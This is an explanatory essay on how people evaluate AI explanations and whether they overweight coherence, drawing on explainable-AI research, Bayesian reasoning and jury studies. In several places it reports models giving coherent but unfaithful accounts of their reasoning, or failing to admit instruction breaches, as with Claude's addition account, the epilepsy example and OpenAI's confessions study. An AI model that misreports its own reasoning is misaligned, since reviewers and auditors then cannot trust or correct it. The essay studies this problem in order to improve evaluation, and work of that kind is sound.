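# How people judge AI explanations, and whether they give coherence too much weight

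## What does a reviewer judge when an AI explains itself?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons along with their answers. For example, a model that advises against a drug will name the medicine it interacts with. A *reviewer* is anyone who has to decide whether to accept the answer, such as a user, a paid rater, a domain expert or an auditor. Reviewers often have little besides the model's reasons to judge by. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests explanations of model behaviour, study whether explanations help reviewers, among other things. A narrower question is whether reviewers give too much weight to coherence, meaning how well the parts of an explanation fit together. A false explanation can be as coherent as a true one, so a reviewer who treats coherence as a sign of truth may accept an explanation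 even when other evidence counts against it.

Suppose a charitable foundation has a language model screen grant proposals before a programme officer reads them. One proposal asks for money to interview 1,200 households in six months, and the model recommends rejecting it because the budget is unrealistic. According to the model's explanation, the budget pays for one interviewer, who would have to complete about 46 interviews a week. The explanation adds that nobody keeps up that pace in rural districts, so the applicants will either overspend or cut the sample. Each step supports the next. But a staffing table near the end of the proposal lists three interviewers, so each would have to complete about 15 interviews a week.

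The officer now has three questions to answer, and it is easy to run them together:

- Is the recommendation right?
- Are the stated reasons true?
- Are they the reasons that produced the output?

The table shows only that one of the stated reasons is false. The recommendation may still be right, since three salaries might not fit into the total, and the officer needs an independent costing to find out. The model may have produced its output because it misread the table, or because it responded to something its explanation never mentions, such as a line in the officer's instructions calling the proposal "probably too ambitious". Neither the proposal nor the costing can show which, so the officer has to experiment on the model, for instance by deleting that line and running the model again.

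### What reviewers get to read

The grant model's reasons are a *written rationale*, free text that argues for an answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups systems by whether they predict and then explain, explain and then predict, or learn to do both together. A system that predicts first draws its answer *y* from the input *x*, then draws the explanation *z* from *x* and *y*, so *z* cannot have helped to produce *y*. In a system that explains first, *y* depends on both *x* and *z*, so the written reasons could have influenced the answer. Most rationales argue one side, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also tested a version that argues for and against the model's answer.

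*Reasoning text*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers introduced it mainly because it improves performance on hard problems. Reviewers seldom see the original text. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, confirms this for Claude. A different model writes the summary, no setting returns the raw text, and many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. An officer who reads the grant model's "thinking" may therefore be reading a summary written by another model.

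*Highlighted input features* mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. One way to find them is to delete each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. On the grant proposal, "one interviewer" and "1,200" might be highlighted. The highlights show which words the answer was sensitive to, but the reviewer has to guess how the model combined them. Some methods score pairs of words or phrases instead, which could show whether the staffing table affected how the model handled the budget text.

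A *description of an internal component* comes from researchers who find patterns of activity inside the model, called features, and trace which ones contribute to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and others did the addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method does give 95, but the model's account left out the lookup features.

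Finally, a model can give *an account of its own conduct*, saying whether it followed its instructions, guessed or cut corners. For OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such a report after its answer. A separate reward model scored the report only for honesty, and admissions in it could not lower the answer's score. On tests built to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI presents this as a proof of concept. It assumes that giving a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier for a model than constructing a coherent fabrication that gets past the judge. That assumption becomes weaker the more a judge rewards coherence for its own sake.

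### Coherence, plausibility and faithfulness

*Coherence* is how well the parts of an explanation fit and support one another, whether or not the explanation is true. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a person. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. A reader can assess coherence from the text alone. Plausibility also depends on the reader, and somebody has to examine the model to assess faithfulness.

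An explanation can be coherent, faithful or plausible without being the other two. Suppose the grant model's output came from the officer's remark about ambition. The rationale about the lone interviewer is then coherent but unfaithful, and an officer who has seen the staffing table will not find it plausible. Now suppose a different rationale contains two contradictory objections, that the applicants ask for too little and that they ask for too much. It is incoherent, and unfaithful for the same reason, but a hurried officer who already distrusts the applicants may find it plausible. Last, suppose the model's output depended on the word "pilot" in the title and on the column layout of the budget, and the explanation lists exactly those two things. It is faithful but incoherent, because the two factors are unrelated, and hardly anyone would accept it as grounds for refusing a grant.

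An explanation can be faithful without being true. If the model did misread the table, "the budget pays for one interviewer" is false but still faithful, because the mistaken count drove the recommendation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can be wrong and still explain accurately how it went wrong. So an officer who refutes a stated reason has not shown that the model's real reason was different.

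Much of the literature treats coherence as part of plausibility. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct, and Sun's definition is similar. This is harmless for most purposes, but it makes it harder to ask whether reviewers *overweight* coherence, that is, let it raise their belief in an account more than it should, given how often false accounts are also coherent. If coherence is part of what "plausible" means, we can't separate its contribution to an explanation's plausibility from that of, say, a reader's own check of the facts.

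### Why human ratings cannot establish faithfulness

The current distinction between plausibility and faithfulness goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They took both terms from earlier writers and complained that colleagues who build language-processing systems kept conflating them, often without saying which one they had measured.

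Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human ratings to judge explanations. People want an explanation because they do not understand the model, so they cannot tell whether the explanation matches it. For the same reason, nobody can write out the correct explanations in advance and score the model against them. Raters therefore report how convincing the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring a model against human-provided reference answers, because these reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do, and an explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes as well.

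Measuring people's decisions instead of their ratings still doesn't show whether an explanation describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users trust the output when the highlights look sensible, distrust it when punctuation is highlighted, and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. Their success shows only that plausible-looking explanations accompanied correct outputs.

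In court, for example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The judge may be worst off when that explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

The argument is convincing when reviewers only read an explanation and score it, but weaker when they can experiment. The programme officer could correct the text to "three interviewers" throughout and run the model again. If the model still recommends rejection in the same terms, the stated reason probably did not cause the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe similar tests, such as erasing the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the decision changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these tests carry over to large language models. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and a missing comma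 can change its output, so the officer would need to try many runs and several wordings before concluding much.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to pass such tests everywhere. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and they wanted faithfulness judged by degree instead of as all or nothing. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), showed that faithfulness is not enough either. It examined systems in which one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. Researchers counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through the position of the highlighted words, for example early in the text for "reject" and late for "fund". To test whether this could happen, Jacovi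 and Goldberg trained a classifier on the positions alone. For one such system, it recovered the decision on film reviews about 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They note that this does not prove the predictors used the signal. Still, a reviewer who saw those highlights would naturally assume that the meaning of the words had mattered.

### Does training favour the plausible?

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied the distinction to large language models that explain themselves. They call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and they claim that training pushes models towards plausibility. Models first learn to imitate human writing, so their explanations sound human by default. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give the kinds of responses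 people prefer. Agarwal and colleagues consider rewarding whatever seems coherent to the rater "effectively equivalent to optimizing for plausibility".

They give the example of a model that predicts the risk of epilepsy. Its explanation to a physician lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels as the factors it used, but it actually used the number of days since the patient's last visit. The physician finds the listed factors medically sensible and doesn't investigate further. They also describe a case where a faithful explanation is of little use. A student who asks for the value of 5! learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from a true report that the model had memorised the answer.

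Agarwal and colleagues did not test the claim about training experimentally, and "equivalent" is too strong. Raters can check facts as well as respond to good prose, and OpenAI describes rewards that combine correctness, helpfulness, style and compliance with instructions. But Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies a weaker claim. If raters cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, they cannot reward faithfulness directly, but they can and do reward explanations that convince them.

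Training can make a model's explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method, which estimates how much each input word mattered, to build stand-ins for faithful explanations, then trained models on them. Faithfulness generally improved, but most of the explanations involved a single word, so the result may not apply to explanations a paragraph long.

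### How recent work uses the distinction

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly take the distinction for granted and argue about how to measure faithfulness. Barez and colleagues break it into four requirements for reasoning text. The steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound by the standards of its field. They relax the last requirement because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies the distinction in a clinical setting, where a language model puts the output of a separate attribution method into words and the evaluation checks each claim in the resulting text.

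Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that needs no one to rate anything. A faithful explanation, they reason, should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They showed an observer a question, the model's answer and a second question that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. The observer predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

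gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or about 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to roughly 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Agarwal and colleagues, that self-explanations merely persuade.

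But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car go straight, on the stated principle of taking no active measures. It swerved when the sexes were swapped, so the principle, though coherent, had not decided the case. The observers were language models, so whether people can get the same information from reasoning text needs to be tested separately.

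The measures also give conflicting results. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of the faithfulness of reasoning text, but the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures. "Faithful" in a recent paper therefore means faithful by a particular test, and two papers may have measured different things.

### Who reviews, and what depends on it

Paid raters review a model's explanations during training, and their judgements shape what the model writes afterwards. If they give coherence too much weight, later versions of the model will probably write more coherent explanations, whether or not those explanations are any truer.

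People who take advice from a model, such as physicians, loan officers and the foundation's programme officer, review one case at a time, and misjudging an explanation can lead them to a wrong decision. Their expertise affects what they find plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. A high plausibility rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who gave it.

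Auditors, developers and regulators read explanations after the fact to find out why a system failed, or whether it behaved as its makers intended. Faithfulness matters most for these readers. If an explanation is unfaithful, a developer will repair the wrong part, and an applicant contesting a rejection will argue against a reason that played no role in it. Researchers belong in this group too. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on reasoning text as an account of what the model had actually done. Among the medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35. About 3% of all the papers relied on it for a safety purpose, such as human oversight or detecting deception.

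## How can an experiment tell overweighting of coherence from reasonable trust?

If a model's explanations are incoherent more often when its answers are wrong, then coherence is evidence that an answer is right, and it is reasonable for a reviewer to trust coherent explanations more. So showing that people believe coherent explanations more than incoherent ones is not enough to establish a bias. The experimenter also has to know how much more people should believe the coherent ones.

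### How much a coherent explanation should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the recommendation is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if right / probability of the evidence if wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the evidence should leave belief where it was, however impressive it looks.

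In an example with invented numbers, the foundation's programme officer uses a grant model that has been right 70% of the time. Before reading the model's explanation, the officer's odds that a recommendation is right are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If the model gives a coherent explanation in 95% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, about 1.19. A coherent explanation then raises the odds to 2.77, a probability of 0.73. It should barely change the officer's confidence, because most wrong recommendations come with coherent explanations too.

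Suppose an independent costing then finds the applicants' budget sufficient, and that this finding is six times as likely if the recommendation to reject is wrong as if it is right. The officer divides the odds by six and gets 0.46, a probability of 0.32 that the recommendation is right. An officer who gives coherence a likelihood ratio of 5 would have gone from 0.70 to 0.92 after reading the explanation. That officer would still be at 0.66 after the costing, and so would keep following the model when the evidence favours overruling it.

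An incoherent explanation should change belief much more than a coherent one. On the same numbers, the model's explanation is incoherent in 5% of the cases it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. That ratio of 0.25 should lower an officer's belief that the model is right from 0.70 to 0.37. Rational officers who read an incoherent explanation would therefore be more than 35 percentage points less confident in the model's answer than those who read a coherent one, and a careless experimenter might report that difference as a bias.

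The benchmark depends on the accuracy of the 95% and 80% figures. To estimate them, a researcher could collect a model's outputs on questions with known answers, have people who do not know which answers are right grade the explanations for coherence, and calculate the percentages from those grades. The figures would surely vary between models and subjects. Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that, once we know whether the recommendation is right, the coherence of the explanation has no bearing on how the costing turns out. That assumption is reasonable for a separate costing but less so for the staffing table, which contradicts the explanation's own premise and so removes most of the support that the later steps seemed to provide.

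### When agreement is evidence

The sentences of an explanation can look like several pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. Whether they are is a question in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability theory to study justified belief. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, starts from the ordinary experience of finding a claim credible because several sources agree on it, even though we do not much trust any of them. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had explained this in 1946 by pointing out that a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one.

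The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the conditions under which Lewis's reasoning holds. Let A be a claim, and let E1 and E2 be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The reports are independent if

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A)

P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A)

where the bar means "given". In words, once we know whether A is true, hearing one witness does not change how likely the other is to report it. Each report must also raise the probability of A a little by itself.

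Suppose each witness is twice as likely to report A when A is true as when it is false. Two independent reports then multiply the odds of A by 4, and five multiply them by 32. If four of the five witnesses are only repeating what they heard from the fifth, the odds just double. And if each report is worthless alone, because the witness is equally likely to report A whether or not it is true, then any number of independent reports leaves the odds unchanged. Olsson proved a general version of this last point, which counts against Laurence BonJour's argument that agreement among independent witnesses could establish a claim even if no single witness deserved any credence.

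A model writes each sentence of an explanation based partly on the earlier ones, so the sentences are not independent reports. Once it has written that the budget pays for one interviewer, it can calculate 46 interviews a week and then predict that the applicants will overspend. It would have written the same things if it had misread the staffing table. So the officer has one report about the number of interviewers, followed by some of its consequences. The arithmetic is correct and the prediction is reasonable, but neither is further evidence that there is only one interviewer.

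Explanations can still be useful. If the model cites the page with the staffing table, the officer can open the proposal and check the table, which is a source separate from the model. Asking the same model to explain itself again is much less helpful, because it may well misread the table in the same way.

Independent judgments are hard to get, even from people. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately and another person breaks any tie. They used existing data from 10 sets of judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the tiebreaker, who had not seen the AI's answer, disagreed with it only 47% of the time. Presumably some cases mislead both people and AI systems.

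Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no numerical measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two accounts is the more probable, even when the sources are fully independent and equally credible. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three statements. One set is more probable when the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other is more probable when they are reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* offers a quasi-ordering instead, which can leave some pairs of accounts unranked.

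Some philosophers think these results prove less than they seem to. Poston (2021) argues that a different model of coherence, based on how well statements explain one another, does capture the force of independent reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherent sets of statements were usually also more probable, on nearly all the established measures of coherence. A reviewer could therefore reasonably use coherence as a rule of thumb, but how well the rule works depends on the kind of error. Trpin and Justin simulated agents who treated a drop in coherence as a warning that something had gone wrong. The agents' beliefs became more accurate when errors were random noise, but tended to become less accurate when the evidence was systematically biased. An AI model that carries one misreading through a whole explanation is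 closer to the biased case.

### What the usual measures record

Few experiments on AI explanations compare people's beliefs with a Bayesian answer, but research on testimony has done so. In *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, Harris and Hahn (2009) included the coherence of the reports in Bayes' theorem, along with prior belief and the reliability of the witnesses.

Quality ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that they record how convincing an explanation is, but a reviewer who rates the lone-interviewer rationale six out of seven may still decide to check the staffing table.

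*Reliance* is how often a reviewer's final decision follows the AI's recommendation. It combines right and wrong recommendations, and it includes cases where the reviewer would have made the same decision anyway. Berger and colleagues excluded those cases by looking only at decisions where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. People can therefore agree with an AI often and still be very reluctant to take its advice.

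*Overreliance* counts only the cases where a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation. This is the harm most people worry about, but a reviewer can reduce it to zero by rejecting every recommendation. Overreliance also rises when a reviewer becomes more willing to accept outputs in general, for instance because the model has a good record, so a rise may have nothing to do with coherence.

The test by Mayne and colleagues is based on *simulatability*, which is how well an explanation helps people predict the model's other outputs. But a reviewer usually needs to know about the case being reviewed. An officer might correctly predict that the grant model will reject every proposal with "pilot" in its title and still not know which of those proposals deserve the money. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) list predicting a model's outputs among the measures that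 are only weakly connected to what people use explanations for.

Confidence calibration compares how sure reviewers are with how often they are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed people a question with a model's explanation of its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. It compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely people's confidence and the model's confidence match how often the answers are correct. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well the two confidence measures distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

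Steyvers and colleagues needed both measures because good calibration does not imply good discrimination. A reviewer who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated if the model is right 70% of the time, but those ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with retrieved evidence or model explanations had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgements were wrong. They might have overweighted coherence, trusted the model too much, or misread a passage, and poor calibration alone is not enough to identify the cause.

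### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

*Discrimination* is how well a reviewer separates correct from incorrect outputs. The *acceptance threshold* is how convinced the reviewer must be before accepting one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out a signal from noise, gives each of them a number. Let H be the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

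d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A higher d' means better discrimination. A lower c means the reviewer accepts outputs more readily, and at c = 0 the reviewer has no bias either way. The formulas assume that the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs are equally spread out.

Suppose that without explanations a reviewer accepts 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and with explanations accepts 90% and 60%.

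| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (F) | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.29 | −0.77 |
| Accuracy if 70% of outputs are right | 74% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 50% of outputs are right | 70% | 65% |

The reviewer has started accepting more outputs but is no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might conclude that the explanations helped slightly or did harm, depending on how many of the test's outputs were wrong.

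Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, others received AI recommendations with or without an explanation, and one group could explore the evidence without getting a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme. Their threshold was lower than that of people working alone, by 0.19 with only a recommendation and by 0.34 with an explanation added. A hit meant finding a theme that was present, so the threshold measures how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they accepted the AI's advice. The explanations also came with cues about uncertainty, so it is hard to tell what caused the further drop.

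Berger and colleagues applied the formulas to advice itself, counting a hit when a person who disagreed with the AI switched to its correct answer. Their data included 16 conditions with explanations, covering more than 50,000 decisions. Explanations did not clearly change d' or the threshold overall.

A lower threshold can be a sign of overweighting. If wrong outputs come with explanations as coherent as those for right outputs, a reviewer who is too impressed by coherence will accept more of both. But a reviewer who has just learned that the model is usually right will do the same, and with good reason. The best threshold depends on how often the model is right and on what each mistake costs:

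best c = (1/d') × ln [(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong output) / (share right × cost of rejecting a right one)]

In the example, 70% of outputs are right. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best threshold for the reviewer without explanations is about −0.77, and the explanations moved the reviewer from an overly cautious threshold to almost exactly that one. If accepting a wrong output is 7/3 times as bad, the best threshold is 0, and the same explanations moved the reviewer further from it. To call a shift in c an error, an experimenter has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is and tell the reviewers.

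### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues' evaluation method accounts for the consequences of each decision. The experimenter lists the possible actions, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and the possible states of the world, such as the recommendation being right or wrong. The experimenter then assigns a score to each combination of action and state, and estimates from data how probable each state is, given what the decision-maker can see. These scores and probabilities are used to calculate what an ideal agent would score if it knew all the probabilities and always took the action with the highest expected score.

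Write R(X) for the ideal agent's average score when it sees the details of each case, X. Write R(∅) for its score when it knows only the overall probabilities and so has to do the same thing every time. Finally, write R(A) for its score when it sees only the decisions that people made without an explanation, and makes the best possible use of them. Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The *theoretic value* is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain by making full use of the case details.
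- The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A), the part of the possible gain that people's own decisions do not already capture.
- The *behavioural value* is the average score of people who see the explanation minus the average score of people who see the same case and the same AI prediction without it.

The definition of theoretic value leaves out the explanation's contents, and Guo and colleagues prove that including them would not change the value. The explanation is computed from the case and the model's prediction, so it cannot add information about the right answer that they don't already contain. An ideal agent that has both therefore gains nothing from the explanation. People can gain from it because they don't notice everything in a case or know what it implies. For example, an explanation that directs the programme officer to the staffing table is useful if the officer had skipped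 it.

They then reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people received AI predictions. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, and the estimated effects of four kinds of explanation on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

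Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how well people did without explanations. People were poor at recognising fake hotel reviews, so they had much room to improve. With the book and beer reviews, most of the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions. Experimenters could have found this out by running a pilot without explanations.

Lai and Tan also tested highlights placed on random words. These highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), nearly as much as the real ones. Berger and colleagues report that the AI in this experiment was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51% of the time, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their accuracy. The random highlights probably worked that way. An explanation can therefore have a high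 behavioural value even though it gives people no good reason to be persuaded.

The ideal agent is still useful for studying coherence if it sees what the reviewers see. After a coherent explanation and a costing in the applicants' favour, an ideal agent in the programme officer's place would overrule the model and be right 68% of the time. The officer who gives coherence a ratio of 5 would follow the model and be right 32% of the time. This comparison measures how much accuracy the officer loses, but it doesn't identify the cause of the mistake.

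### Varying coherence and contrary evidence separately

That officer reached 0.66 by overweighting coherence. A second officer could weigh coherence correctly and still reach 0.66 by treating the costing as only 1.4 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. A third could reach it by starting out 91% sure that the model was right. An experimenter can tell the three apart with a crossed design, in which some reviewers read a coherent explanation and others an incoherent one, and half of each group also receives the contrary finding. The table gives the belief each kind of officer would report in each condition, using the same invented numbers as before.

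| What the officer does | Coherent, no costing | Coherent, contrary costing | Incoherent, no costing | Incoherent, contrary costing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Gives coherence a ratio of 5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Gives the costing too little weight | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Starts out 91% sure of the model | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
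| Discounts the costing only when the explanation is coherent | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

An experimenter who showed only coherent explanations could not distinguish an officer who overweights coherence from one who has great trust in the model, because both go from 0.92 to 0.66. They differ only when the explanation is incoherent. The model's past accuracy may also justify great trust, so the experimenter should ask for a probability before showing any explanation. The last row could result from a *coherence shift*, in which people change their ratings of individual pieces of evidence to fit the conclusion they are moving towards.

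Random assignment can make reasonable trust look like overweighting. If the experimenter assigns coherent and incoherent explanations at random, regardless of whether the recommendation is right, coherence has a likelihood ratio of 1 in that experiment. Participants do not know this and may be applying a ratio that has served them well elsewhere, which it would be unfair to call a bias. The experimenter can tell them how often right and wrong recommendations come with coherent explanations, or let them learn these rates from practice cases with feedback.

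The coherent and incoherent versions must be as similar as possible in everything but coherence. For the grant proposal, the experimenter could keep the lone interviewer and the 46 interviews a week, then state that interviewers in rural districts manage that pace easily, and still conclude that the applicants will overspend. The length and tone would be about the same, but the new sentence is also harder to believe by itself, so the versions would differ in plausibility too. Dahlman and Mackor (2019), in *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, describe an influential model of jurors' reasoning that treats plausibility, or fit with background knowledge, as one component of coherence, along with consistency and completeness. An experiment on coherence alone has to keep plausibility separate.

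Probability offers a way to check. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, one of several that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, compares how probable two statements are together with how probable they would be together if they were unrelated:

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

A separate group of raters could estimate how likely each sentence is to be true by itself, and how likely it is if the others are true. The experimenter would then choose pairs of explanations whose sentences are equally likely by themselves and differ only in how well they support each other.

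Length and expressed confidence are known to affect how people judge explanations. Steyvers and colleagues wrote explanations in three lengths, each with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answer even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A coherent explanation will often be longer because it includes the steps that connect its claims, so an experiment that does not match lengths may measure the effect of length instead of coherence. Longer explanations can also contain more facts to check, which is a good reason for a change of belief. Fluency needs to be matched too, since deleting sentences to break an argument can easily make it read badly.

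Reviewers may also miss the contrary finding or already know the answer. To check whether they noticed the finding, the experimenter can ask them afterwards what the costing concluded. To check what they already knew, the experimenter can have them answer the question unaided beforehand. The contrary finding also has to be only moderately strong. If it is decisive, everyone will reject the recommendation and any effect of coherence will disappear.

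*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design, but uses language models as the judges. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or violated exactly one. When a recommendation violated a criterion, the models were always shown a review that revealed it. The experimenters kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice, from no account to an eight-step one that, for wrong recommendations, included a false claim that the assistant had rechecked the violated criterion.

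The model reviewers caught nearly every wrong recommendation whichever account they read, but longer accounts led them to reject more of the correct ones. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, the reviewers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones stayed roughly level (d' between about 2.3 and 2.7), while their threshold moved towards rejection.

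Chen and colleagues varied how much checking an account claimed, not its coherence. Accounts that claimed more checking were also longer, although they point out that false rejections stopped rising between the two longest accounts. They also never removed the contrary review, so they could not see how the models would have judged the same wrong recommendation without it. The models rejected over 99% of wrong recommendations even without an account, so the test had little room to show that an account improved detection. The results also provide little evidence about errors that are harder to spot.

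## Why do people find coherent accounts convincing?

Psychologists studied how people respond to coherent accounts long before anyone had to review an AI's explanation. Many of their participants were mock jurors, who read or watched trial evidence and gave a verdict with no legal effect. Like the programme officer with the grant proposal, a juror has to reach one decision from many pieces of conflicting evidence. None of the experiments described below involved an AI system. They can suggest why a reviewer might give coherence too much weight, but they cannot show that reviewers of AI explanations do.

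### Jurors build a story from the evidence

Evidence at a trial comes out of order and with gaps. Each witness describes only what they saw, and sometimes nobody saw the most important event. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, propose that jurors cope with this in three stages. First, they build a chronological story in which events cause one another and people act on their goals, and they fill its gaps with what they know about similar events. Then they learn the possible verdicts, and the conditions for each, from the judge's instructions. Finally, they look for the verdict that best matches the story. For example, if a juror's story has the defendant pinned against a wall, the juror must decide whether that counts as "unable to escape", a condition for self-defence.

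On this account, the *story model*, jurors base their decision on the story and no longer consult the original evidence directly. Their confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, and whether a rival story is also coherent. Hastie and Pennington count plausibility as part of coherence, so their work can't isolate the effect of how well a story's parts fit together. They also claim that jurors give less weight than an ideal evaluator would to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each inference.

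Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, tested the model on people drawn from jury pools. Hastie (2008) recounts in *What's the story?* that these people summarised the evidence as stories rather than as arguments for and against, and that people who reached different verdicts had built different stories. In a later memory test, mock jurors were more likely to "recognise" a sentence as part of the trial if it belonged to the story behind their own verdict. Hastie also describes 20 students who thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, and only one fully considered every condition in the judge's instructions.

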